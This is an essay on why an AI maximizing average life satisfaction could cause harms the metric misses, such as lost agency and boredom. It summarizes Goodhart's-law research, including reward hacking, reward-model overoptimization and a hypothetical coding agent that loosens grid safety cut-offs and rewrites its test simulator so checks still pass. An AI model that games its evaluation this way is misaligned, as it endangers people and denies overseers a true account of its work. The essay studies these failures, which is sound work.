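# Near-Optimal Worlds and the Harms a Welfare Metric Cannot Register

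## What welfare metrics measure and how a harm can escape them

A near-optimal world scores close to the highest attainable value on some optimizer's objective. One example would be a society whose members rate their satisfaction with life at 9.8 out of 10 on average, and where an AI system runs the economy, public services and much of daily life to keep that average as high as possible. No country has come near such a score. Finland, first in the world rankings for the ninth year running, averaged 7.764 on a similar question, according to Workplace Insight's *Finland is yet again the world's happiest country. UK and Canada slide* (2026). The imagined society has presumably dealt with most poverty, illness and loneliness, since people who suffer from these tend to give low ratings. But its people might still have lost the ability to run their own affairs, or have nothing left to aim for,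 or spend most of the day bored and no longer see this as something to complain about. The question is whether such harms could be widespread while the average stays at 9.8, and how anyone would find out.

Average life satisfaction is a welfare metric here, meaning a number that represents how well people's lives are going. It is also the AI's objective, the quantity its builders made or trained it to increase. And it is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want, in this case good lives. A number doesn't have to be all three. For example, a statistics office can publish average life satisfaction as a welfare metric without optimizing anything. A video platform that maximizes viewing time has an objective, but few people would call it welfare.

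Some researchers want AI systems to optimize for well-being. Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2024) review such proposals in *Positive AI* and note that in 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta named well-being as the proper goal of AI. They explain that any such system needs a proxy because nobody can observe well-being directly, and because it changes slowly while AI systems optimize in fast cycles. A designer who wants feedback within days will be tempted to use a quicker, cruder measure.

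The gap between proxy and goal may matter more as the optimizer gets stronger. In *What failure looks like*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) contrasts improving someone's reported life satisfaction with helping that person live a good life, and reducing reported crimes with preventing crime. Trial and error works well on anything that people can measure over short periods. Machine learning extends it to far more strategies, some of which improve the measurement without advancing the goal. In Christiano's example, police forces that aim for fewer complaints and a greater reported sense of security end up hiding failures and suppressing complaints. He presents this as a forecast reasoned from incentives.

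### The questions people answer

Most welfare metrics of this kind come from surveys of subjective well-being, in which people report how they feel and how they judge their lives. The OECD's *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), its guidance for statistics offices, divides the subject into life evaluation, affect (feelings) and eudaimonia (the sense that one is living well, with purpose, competence and some autonomy). By 2023, close to 90% of OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, collected data on life satisfaction.

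OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025) words the standard life satisfaction question as "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?" People answer on a scale from 0, "not at all satisfied", to 10, "completely satisfied". The phrase "these days" steers them towards a considered judgement rather than their mood at the moment. The OECD advises survey designers who have room for only one question to use this one, so a government that wanted a single number for an AI to maximize would quite likely pick it.

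The Cantril ladder differs in that each respondent defines the ends of the scale. Respondents picture a ladder with steps from 0 to 10, where the top is the best possible life for them and the bottom is the worst, and say which step they are on. A person whose idea of the best possible life becomes more modest may therefore choose a higher step without any change in circumstances. The World Happiness Report bases its country rankings on this question, using Gallup polls that reach more than 100,000 people a year.

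Questions about feelings cover a short, definite period. In the OECD version, people say how much of the previous day they felt happy, worried, calm and sad. A longer version adds angry, joyful, tired and stressed. For the question on purpose, people rate how worthwhile the things they do in their lives are. An extended module adds statements about whether people can do what they want and value and whether they get a sense of accomplishment on most days, but many surveys will have no space for it.

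There is a good argument for asking only one overall question. The World Happiness Report team defends the ladder as democratic because it lets respondents decide what matters in a life. Someone who prizes independence can give a dependent life a lower score. Freedom to make life choices is one of six factors that together account for more than three-quarters of the variation in national averages, though the team warns that these are correlations. So life evaluations seem to carry some information about agency, at least among countries that score below 8. No country's data can show whether they would still do so at 9.8.

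### What counts as a harm

The OECD treats subjective well-being as one part of well-being, alongside health, income, safety, knowledge and skills, and social connections. The World Happiness Report team goes further, holding that these other things are good because they help people feel good. This disagreement is about what makes a life go well, so better surveys would not resolve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the answers into three families, each of which implies its own idea of harm.

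Suppose a woman in the 9.8 society lets an AI assistant choose her job, her home and most of her friends. The choices are excellent and she is pleased with them. She has not made a serious decision in ten years and would no longer know how to. Is she worse off?

Hedonists hold that well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. On their view, she has lost something only if her days contain less pleasure or more pain than they otherwise would. But even a hedonist has reason to distrust the life satisfaction question, because a person can enjoy few of her waking hours and still rate her life as a whole a 10.

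Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what she wants, so harm is the frustration of a desire. If the woman wanted to direct her own life, she is worse off, even if she falsely believes that she directs it. Merely adding up satisfied desires gives odd results. In a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a drug gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning, and the supply is free and endless. Taking it every day would add thousands of satisfied desires to a life without, it seems, improving it. (An optimizer that counted satisfied desires could raise its score by creating desires that are easy to satisfy.) Many desire theorists therefore give priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, or to what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

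The third family consists of objective list theories, which hold that certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not she enjoys or wants them. Some philosophers include autonomy on the list, in which case the woman has suffered a loss even if she doesn't mind. Critics find it elitist to tell contented people that they lack something. One reply is a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit only people who also enjoy or want them, but this makes her case uncertain again.

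The theories also suggest different measures. A hedonist would look first at reports of feelings, ideally hour by hour. Life satisfaction best fits desire theories, since people who judge their lives as a whole presumably compare what they have with what they want. An objective list requires more than a survey of attitudes, because someone has to check whether people actually have goods such as knowledge, friends and autonomy.

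### Omission, adjustment and averaging

In this section, *v* is how well a person's life actually goes, according to whichever theory of welfare is correct, and *M* is the published metric. A harm is unregistered when some change lowers *v* for some people while *M* stays level or rises. Someone who gives up a little choice for much better health, and is better off overall, has not been harmed in this sense. A harm can be unregistered even if people complain about it every day, as long as the complaints don't affect *M*.

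A loss can go unrecorded at each step between a person's circumstances and a national satisfaction average. Her circumstances affect how satisfied she actually is, which survey researchers call latent satisfaction. She reports that as a number from 0 to 10, and statisticians average the numbers.

The simplest way for a harm to escape a welfare metric is for the metric to omit the good that is lost. *Psychological richness*, a term from the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi and colleagues, may be one such good. It covers novelty, mental engagement and experiences that change a person's perspective, sometimes through adversity. *Psychological richness as a distinct dimension of well-being* (2025) argues that measures of happiness and of meaning may not fully capture it. Respondents can also leave out a loss themselves, because they cannot lower their ratings of their lives for something they do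 not know about, such as the decay of a skill that nobody has yet needed. Leaving a good out of a metric does no damage by itself, but optimizing that metric can. Formal models describe conditions under which an optimizer will deplete an omitted good to gain a little more of what the metric counts.

Adjustment takes longer. People may get used to a loss until it no longer affects how they feel (hedonic adaptation), or stop wanting what they have come to think of as impossible (adaptive preference). Or they may feel as bad as ever but use the scale differently, so that a 7 now means what a 5 once did (rescaling). In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, the economists Prati and Senik (2026) formally describe adaptation as a change over time in the function that turns circumstances into satisfaction, and rescaling as a change only in the function that turns satisfaction into a reported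 number. Either can produce the same unchanging reports, and no study has yet definitively separated them. In Ukraine, average reported life satisfaction was the same in 2023 as in 2018, before the full-scale Russian invasion, but an index that Prati and Senik corrected for rescaling fell. The correction relies on people's ratings of their own past, so its accuracy depends on assumptions about memory.

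Averaging hides losses even when every respondent answers accurately. If 98% of people answer 10 and 2% answer 0, the mean is 9.8. In a country of ten million, the 2% would be 200,000 people. The OECD therefore tells statistics offices to publish the spread of answers and the share of people at 4 or below along with the mean, which would expose such a group.

The welfare metric would not expose a diffuse harm, one spread thinly over many people with no single victim or event to point to. If the mean is 9.8 on a 0–10 scale, the standard deviation cannot exceed 1.4 points, and a random sample of 3,000 people gives the mean to within about 0.05 points. A harm that lowers everyone's score by 0.03 points would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. Ten such losses would produce a detectable drop, but by then it would be hard to tell which of them to reverse. An AI that questioned the whole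 population would avoid sampling error, but small gains elsewhere could still hide each small loss. For this reason, *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) calls for separate safeguards for each dimension of a good life, so that a gain in one cannot offset serious deterioration in another. The framework has not yet had a field trial.

### Anomie, lost agency and boredom

Anomie is a weakening of the shared norms that tell people what to aim for and when they have enough. Durkheim's *Le Suicide* (1897) established the term in sociology, using it to explain why suicides rise after sudden prosperity as well as after economic disaster. Durkheim argued that human desires have no natural limit, so when society stops setting one, people want without end and cannot be content. Textbooks sometimes define anomie as "normlessness", but Puffer (2009) objects to that definition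 in *Durkheim Did Not Say "Normlessness"*. On Durkheim's account, anomie makes people unhappy, which a satisfaction survey should detect. Anomie is most likely to escape the survey if people adjust to it. Durkheim thought this had happened in trade and industry, where anomie had become permanent and people had come to regard constant discontent as human nature. Average satisfaction may also miss some of the harm because it leaves out people who have died by suicide.

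Agency is a person's capacity to make choices that affect what happens, including the skills this takes. Welfare metrics can miss a loss of agency most obviously by omitting it. A general satisfaction question does not test skills, and the woman with the AI assistant would probably give a high rating to the OECD's statement about being able to do what one wants and values. People also hold agency collectively. Christiano expects that humans could gradually lose their influence over the direction of society while growing richer, without any clear moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Because each citizen has only a tiny share of that influence to begin with, the loss is very diffuse.

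*The meaning of boredom* uses a definition from the psychologist John Eastwood and colleagues, who describe boredom as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". It can be a passing state or a lasting tendency. The OECD's list of feelings experienced yesterday does not include boredom. The nearest item, a statement about daily life being full of interesting things, is part of a five-item mental health index, and the OECD recommends against reporting those items separately. A welfare metric can therefore miss boredom by leaving it out, even though boredom is unpleasant and people know when they are bored.

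A bad feeling can also go away while its cause remains. The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argues in *The bright side of boredom* (2014) that boredom warns people when what they are doing no longer satisfies them and moves them to change goals. Without it, he argues, they would stay stuck in unfulfilling situations. An AI that kept everyone mildly amused could remove this warning. Scores for feelings would improve, and whether anyone had been harmed would depend on the theory of well-being.

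### How anyone could know

If a harm does not change a welfare metric, the metric cannot provide evidence of it, and anyone who claims the harm exists needs other evidence. Otherwise, a critic could allege a hidden loss in any contented society and nobody could disprove it. The World Happiness Report team maintains that the only way to know how someone is feeling is to ask. If that is right, there can be no evidence of a loss of feeling that no question can reveal, though there can still be evidence of a loss of skill or political influence.

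One alternative is a second measure, such as suicide rates, a test of skills or a different survey question. It may also miss some harms, and when two measures disagree, someone still has to argue about which to believe. Another alternative is to look at people's choices. Prati and Senik cite work by Daniel Benjamin and colleagues (2012) in which the pursuit of happiness explained people's choices in only 80% of cases, which suggests that people want things besides the feelings and satisfaction that surveys record. But choices are informative only where people have real alternatives and understand them, and in a society that an AI manages closely they may have neither. Where measures and choices both fail, only philosophical argument remains. It rests on judgements about cases like the woman and her assistant, and thoughtful people disagree about those cases. Anyone who reports an unregistered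 harm therefore has to say which kind of evidence they relied on, because each is open to different objections.

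## Mathematical models of maximizing an incomplete measure

Economists and AI researchers have studied mathematically what happens when someone maximizes a measure that leaves out part of what they want. They assume that the measure differs from the goal, and work out how large the resulting loss gets, when it begins and what would prevent it.

Much of this work starts from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. The best-known wording is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Taken literally, this is too strong, because many targets do some good for a while. It would be more useful to know how far one can pursue a target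 before it stops helping.

### Dividing resources between satisfaction and agency

Suppose a society has 100 units of resources, say of people's time and attention. It spends *s* units on whatever makes people satisfied and *a* units on whatever maintains their agency, so *s* + *a* = 100. How well lives go is

*v* = √*s* + √*a*

The square roots give both goods diminishing returns, so the first few units put into either one matter much more than later ones. The welfare metric, *M* = √*s*, covers only satisfaction and runs from 0 to 10, like a survey scale.

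An even split is best for people. Each good then contributes 7.07, and *v* is 14.14. But the metric *M* is only 7.07, so an optimizer maximizing it will keep moving resources out of agency.

| Metric *M* | Spent on satisfaction | Spent on agency | Value *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.07 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 9 | 81 | 19 | 13.36 |
| 9.8 | 96.04 | 3.96 | 11.79 |
| 9.9 | 98.01 | 1.99 | 11.31 |
| 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 |

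At 99% of the metric's maximum, value has dropped to 11.31, and at the maximum it is 10. Most of the loss occurs near the maximum. Raising the metric from 9 to 9.9 lowers value by about 2.3 units per point, while raising it from 9.9 to 10 lowers value by about 13 units per point. As a function of the metric, value is *v* = *M* + √(100 − *M*²), which peaks at *M* ≈ 7.07 and drops ever more steeply as *M* approaches 10. Near the top, a small gain in satisfaction takes a lot of resources, and those are the last resources supporting agency, where they do the most good.

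Anyone who watched only the metric would see uninterrupted progress. The final tenth of a point is about twice the margin of error of a survey of 3,000 people, yet it lowers *v* by almost two-thirds as much as the whole climb from 9 to 9.9. If an optimizer stopped at 9, *v* would be within 6% of its best level.

These numbers are illustrative and depend on the choice of functions. If value were *s* + *a*, moving resources from agency to satisfaction would not reduce total value. With a logarithm in place of √*a*, value would fall without limit as agency approached zero. Choosing between these functions requires a judgment about how bad a life with no agency would be, which can't be made mathematically.

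### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied the general case. In their model, the world has *L* attributes that a human cares about, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so nobody can raise every attribute forever, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The human can change the world only through a robot and can describe only *J* < *L* of the attributes to it. The robot then raises a proxy that depends on those *J* attributes alone.

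Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score. This is why agency ends at zero in the example above. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this outcome may not be bad, since the minimum could be a tolerable level.

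Their second theorem gives conditions for unlimited harm, under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes the human's utility below any given level, whichever attributes the human chose and however the robot optimizes. Formally, for every utility level *u*, the set of feasible states with utility of at least *u* must be compact (here, closed and bounded). Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable. Given some technical assumptions, diminishing returns ensure this if the benefit of each attribute per unit of resources shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. The society with 100 units has diminishing returns, but agency there can't go below zero, so the loss stops at 4.14 units.

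Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a content feed. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but gives the system only the first two to optimize. Overall utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below its starting point. The same happens with every other pair, including those that contain community well-being. Choosing worthier attributes for the proxy therefore doesn't help in the long run if the list is still incomplete.

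### Changing the proxy along the way

In the same model, a human can avoid this harm by changing the proxy while the robot is working. If the robot might waste resources, destroying a lot of one good to gain a little of another, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers omitted attributes only to raise the ones in the proxy. The human gives it a proxy made up of the *J* attributes that currently bring the most benefit per unit of resources, lets it run briefly, looks at the result and issues a new proxy. They prove that each round makes the human better off as long as the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast the human reacts. The guarantee ends once the top *J* + 1 attributes bring equal benefit per unit of resources.

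Suppose the society starts with 20 units in satisfaction and 80 in agency, for a value of 13.42. Another unit in satisfaction would add more value than another in agency, so the government tells the AI to maximize satisfaction. At 50 units each, another unit in either would add the same value. If the government stops there, it has reached the best possible outcome using a proxy that omits agency.

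But the government has to know when to stop, and it can't tell from the metric, which is still rising as smoothly at 7.07 as before. Updating the proxy works only if someone has a separate idea of how much agency people have left and what it is worth to them. It also requires that humans remain able to change the proxy, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress. But if the omitted good is people's capacity to run their own affairs, optimization could wear down the capacity they need to correct the proxy.

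### Effort that nobody measures

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about human workers decades earlier. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) modelled an employee with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. They proved that pay tied to the measurable tasks draws effort away from the rest. For instance, a school that pays teachers for test results should expect them to spend less time encouraging curiosity and good conduct, even if the teachers care about both.

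Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this model to AI. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designers wanted. In their version, an AI system spreads a limited budget of effort over several dimensions of quality, and its evaluators score only some of them. The system doesn't care solely about its score, because training may have instilled some of the designers' actual goals. The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the score drives its behaviour. If *w* is how much a dimension really matters and *r* is how much the evaluation rewards it, the distortion index is

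*D* = λ*r*/*w* + (1 − λ) for a measured dimension

*D* = 1 − λ for an unmeasured dimension

The index compares the weight the system puts on a dimension with the weight that dimension deserves. Unmeasured dimensions always have the lowest index. Wang and Huang prove that the system never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into them and that the overall result falls short of the best possible one. An employer can only guess at the corresponding numbers for a human worker, but AI developers can often calculate *r* from the reward model and estimate *w* by asking users or experts, so they could rank the likely distortions before releasing a system.

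In the two-good society, suppose satisfaction and agency each have a true weight of 1, the evaluation rewards only satisfaction, also with a weight of 1, and λ is one half. Satisfaction then has an index of 1 and agency an index of 0.5. The system maximizes √*s* + ½√*a*, so it spends 80 units on satisfaction and 20 on agency. The resulting value is 13.42, about 5% below the maximum. In this example, an AI that has absorbed just half of what people want does far less damage than one that pursues only the metric.

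This calculation also reveals a mistake in the paper. Wang and Huang take an index above 1 to mean too much effort and an index below 1 to mean too little. But satisfaction has an index of exactly 1 here and gets 80 units when the ideal is 50. If the evaluation rewards it with a weight of 0.9, its index drops to 0.95 and it still gets 78. Satisfaction gets too much in both cases because it receives resources that agency loses. The index is better read as a ranking of what the system will favour over what.

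Wang and Huang also claim that a single overall score is the worst kind of evaluation because it squeezes every dimension into one number, which would make average life satisfaction a terrible objective. But how well lives go, *v*, is also a single number in the example, and a system that maximized it would do no harm. The damage depends on how much the score drops, if at all, when a good is lost. If people's ratings reflected agency at half its true weight, maximizing them would again give a value of 13.42, which avoids more than 80% of the loss. At a fifth of its true weight, the value would be 11.77. To judge life satisfaction as an objective, one would therefore want to know how far people's ratings fall when they lose agency.

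If a fixed fraction of an AI's tool pairs interact in ways that can go wrong, the number of things worth checking grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang prove that, under this assumption, the share covered by evaluation shrinks towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows as fast. They also conjecture, with only a partial argument, that beyond some level of capability a system will start trying to make the evaluation itself less accurate. With a satisfaction survey, that might mean lowering people's idea of the best possible life.

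### Errors in the measure

A measure can also include every relevant good and still be wrong because of error. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the measured score as the true value plus an error, and study what happens to the true value as selection on the score becomes stricter. For example, a government might try thousands of policies and keep those with the highest satisfaction scores.

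Whether stricter selection on the score keeps improving the true value depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy one. If both the true value and the error follow a bell curve, which has thin tails, stricter selection keeps improving the true value, though the score very slowly becomes less informative about differences among the top policies. If the error has a somewhat thicker tail and the true value has an upper limit, the true value rises to a plateau and stays there. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law, because further optimization is useless but harmless.

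With a heavy-tailed error, the true value of the chosen policies rises and then falls as the required score increases. Once the required score is extremely high, a policy that reaches it probably did so through one enormous error, so its score is almost no evidence of its merits. In the limit, if the error is independent of the true value and the true value has an upper limit, the chosen policies are no better than policies picked at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule for heavy-tailed cases. If the correlation between score and true value is 0.9, it may be counterproductive to select more strictly than the top 49%. Safely selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

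Maximizing a flawed measure can give worse results than random selection only if the measure's error is related to the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the largest errors occur among the worst options. In this case, maximizing the measure drives the true value down without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of true value. They also simulate a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The version that scored highest on the measure scored 986 on real satisfaction, while the best available version scored 56,539.

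*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how the outcome of optimization depends on the relationship between the true value and the error, and not only on the error's tail. If both are normally distributed and correlated, optimization still raises the true value as long as it varies more than the error. But in one heavy-tailed example, where large errors occur with low true values, optimization pushes the true value to its minimum, and the true value reaches that minimum faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter.

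An average of survey answers can't exceed 10, and with thousands of respondents it contains little random error, so ordinary survey noise is unlikely to cause the heavy-tailed kind of failure. The danger would come from a society where lives go very badly and people still answer 10, because the worse their lives were, the larger the error would be. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss this possibility for measures in general and call their discussion somewhat speculative. The theorems don't show whether such a society could exist.

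### How much optimization is too much

A flawed objective can be useful when a weak optimizer pursues it and disastrous when a strong one does. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove versions of both claims for objectives that depend only on outcomes and stay fixed once the designer has set them. Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing simulation tests. An incompetent agent would rarely get its changes accepted. A very capable one could loosen the safety cut-offs that cause most outages and rewrite the simulator so that the tests still pass, until the grid suffers a catastrophic blackout.

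Marklund and colleagues' main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain if a highly capable AI is to avoid catastrophe. They define catastrophe relative to how things stood before the AI arrived. The minimum is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of fallback outcomes the AI needs because most outcomes are unattainable. For the coding agent, they suggest terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. The theorem relies on the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets the AI generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but they expect the requirement to remain prohibitive. Still, neither version captures much of the structure in human preferences, such as the fact that almost anyone who dislikes one kind of blackout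 dislikes the others too.

The more hopeful result, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an AI that must stay close to behaviour that was reasonable before it knew anything about the world or the designer's wishes. Given any amount of information about people's preferences, however small, some objective pursued with some strength of optimization improves on that starting point. The result holds under a mild condition, but it does not provide a way to find the right strength, and a particular flawed objective might not help at any strength.

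The two-good society has a middle range of this kind. If it starts with 20 units in satisfaction, value is 13.42. As the AI raises the metric, value rises to 14.14, falls back to 13.42 when the metric reaches 8.94, and ends at 10. An AI that cannot push the metric past 8.94 leaves people at least as well off as before, even though its objective is unchanged.

The best-known early experiment on this pattern used language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then optimize a chatbot against it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far this optimization can go before quality drops. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences and optimized language models against those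 proxies.

The large model's score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. When the researchers generated *n* answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, the large model's score followed the formula *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the optimized system had moved from the original, and α and β depend on the quality of the proxy. The researchers chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held with 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data led to better results. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that, because their "true" score was itself the output of a model, they could not test the gap between what people say they prefer and what they want.

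Gao and colleagues explain the decline using David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's (2018) classification of Goodhart effects. Regressional effects come from noise, as when a government picks a policy whose high score was partly luck. With bell-curve noise, more optimization should never lower the true score, so this kind of noise can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues think it was mostly an extremal effect, in which a relationship holds over the familiar range and breaks down outside it. Longer answers might be better up to a point, and a proxy trained on short ones would keep rewarding length beyond it. They see a resemblance to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's omitted attributes. The link between satisfaction and freedom across countries could similarly break down at averages that no country has reached. In causal effects, the measure and the goal share a common cause, so raising one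 does not raise the other. Adversarial effects occur when the system manipulates the measure on purpose. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for that, and warned that their formulas might fail for stronger ones.

Later work found that the decline is common but not universal. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simple agents in many small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching paths, using proxies that differed from the true reward to varying degrees. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. The percentage shouldn't be applied to social policy, because the researchers generated the rewards at random, but the result is evidence against the idea that an imperfect proxy always becomes harmful. They also devised a rule for stopping training early that provably avoids the decline in their setting.

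A common safeguard is to penalize a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this worked no better than stopping early. Majka and El-Mhamdi also cite a 2024 proof that, when rewards are heavy-tailed, there is always some behaviour that earns an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward with only a small penalty.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a pessimistic conclusion from the theoretical results. They argue that because nobody can write down what people want as a formula, nobody can know how the errors in a proxy are distributed, and so nobody can predict where optimization becomes harmful. They consider the harmful regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on optimization. They seem right that the error distribution is unknowable, and this seems true of welfare metrics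 as well. But not knowing the distribution also makes it hard to call any regime the default, and the theorems they rely on cover only a few specific distributions.

### When the loss disappears

Every loss in the two-good society comes from the assumption that satisfaction and agency compete for the same resources. If each instead had its own resources, so that giving up agency could not increase satisfaction, an efficient optimizer of the metric would leave agency's share alone. This may be realistic for some kinds of agency. Letting people vote, for example, uses few resources that could otherwise make them more satisfied.

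The loss also disappears if people can't be satisfied without agency. If the metric were √(*s* × *a*), it would be zero for a society with no agency and would peak at the even split, where value is highest. A weaker connection prevents part of the loss. Wang and Huang note that an unmeasured good can benefit from effort the system puts into a measured one, and they argue that some neglect remains unless the two go together perfectly.

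The models also assume that the metric can always increase, but a survey scale has a maximum. If everyone already answered 10 when satisfaction received 81 units, an optimizer would gain nothing by taking the other 19. This protection could be fragile in practice, because a few people will always answer 9, and an AI that maximized the average would keep spending resources on them.

Now suppose the AI doubles the society's resources to 200 and spends all of them on satisfaction. Value is then √200, or 14.14, the same as under the even split of 100. People have lost all of their agency but are, on balance, as well off as before. They are still much worse off than they could be, since an even split of 200 would give 20. Whether this counts as a harm depends on the comparison. It doesn't under the definition used earlier, by which a harm lowers how well someone's life goes. It looks more like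 a very large missed opportunity, which a welfare metric would not show either.

The mathematics doesn't depend on what *a* stands for. It could stand for purpose, religious observance or hours spent outdoors, and value would still fall from 14.14 to 10. The omitted good matters in these models because the researchers included it in the definition of value. Showing that agency or purpose really is such a good would take a philosophical argument that it makes lives better apart from its effect on satisfaction. It would also take evidence that people's ratings barely fall when they lose it, and that the last gains in satisfaction use up something the good requires. The woman who lets an AI assistant choose her job and her friends fits the models if making those choices herself would have left her less satisfied. Otherwise, an AI could have maximized her rating without taking the decisions away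 from her.

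## Whether a loss that nobody feels is a harm

The best-known argument that people can lose something without feeling it is a thought experiment from the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In it, a machine can give a person any experience, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while the person's body floats in a tank with electrodes attached to the brain. The user doesn't remember plugging in and believes everything is real. In Nozick's 1989 version, the choice is for life, and everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others. Kraut (2024) takes Nozick's main claim to be that people would not choose such a life and should not.

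As an argument about well-being, it runs as follows:

1. If only experiences affect how well a person's life goes, then a life in the machine is better for that person than a real life that feels less good.
2. A life in the machine would feel better than an ordinary real life.
3. A life in the machine would not be better for the person.
4. Therefore, something other than experience affects how well a life goes.

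Almost all the dispute is about the third premise. The evidence for it is that most people refuse the machine, but a majority can be wrong about what is good for them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, the argument works best as an inference to the best explanation: many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that contact with reality is good for people. The inference fails if people refuse the machine for some other reason.

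If the argument succeeds, average life satisfaction can't be a complete measure of welfare, since people in the machine could all rate their lives a 10. They would also have lost nearly all their agency while still feeling that they made their own decisions.

### Asking people who are already in the machine

In 1994 Adam Kolber reversed the question, suggesting that people who value reality should want to leave the machine if they learn that they are already in it. Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this on undergraduates. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a man comes to the door, explains that the student's whole life has been a computer program, and offers to unplug them. Some students got no details about their real lives. Others were told that they were really inmates of a maximum-security prison or multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

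Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's original. In another, a stranger named Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for good. Students given this scenario had to say what would be best for Boris himself. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, gave online workers a similar story but made the two lives equally happy. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, offered online workers a far more enjoyable life in the machine and told one group that all their family and friends had already moved into their own machines.

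| Survey | Respondents | Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 84% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave for an undescribed real life | 54% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave for prison | 13% |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave for a rich life in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | About 80 students | Boris, with the machine far more enjoyable | 45.5% |
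| Rowland | 81 online workers | Boris, with equal happiness | 90% |
| Weijers | 140 online workers | Enter a far more enjoyable machine | 58% |
| Weijers | 101 online workers | The same, after family and friends have entered | 32% |

De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they are used to, whether it is real or virtual. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds risk aversion as another possible influence. But if this status quo bias were the whole explanation, people in the machine should stay there about as often as people in reality stay in reality, and they don't. When they were told nothing about the life outside, 54% wanted to leave. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says 13% wanted to leave, but that figure comes from the version of the question in which reality is a prison, so it makes the bias look much stronger than it was.

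One crude way to remove the bias is to average the answers to the original question, where habit favours reality, with those to the reversed one, where habit favours the machine, which gives 69% for reality. De Brigard also tried a reversed version that stressed how different the life outside would be, and 59% chose to stay in the machine. When Basil Smith (2011) gave a similar version to a more varied group in two countries, 71% chose to stay. Using these results instead lowers the average to about 63% and 57% respectively. None of these figures is precise. De Brigard had only 24 people in each of his three main groups, so his percentages could easily be off by 20 points. As Weijers points out, he also never asked any of them Nozick's original question.

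In Weijers's own studies, support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher in the story of Boris than in Nozick's scenario. Weijers attributes 16 of those points to removing distracting details, 12 to choosing for a stranger and 12 to splitting Boris's past between the two lives. Status quo bias therefore explains 12 to 24 points, depending on whether choosing for a stranger counts as a way of reducing it. That is a substantial part of the original majority against the machine but not all of it, and almost half the students still chose a much less enjoyable reality for Boris.

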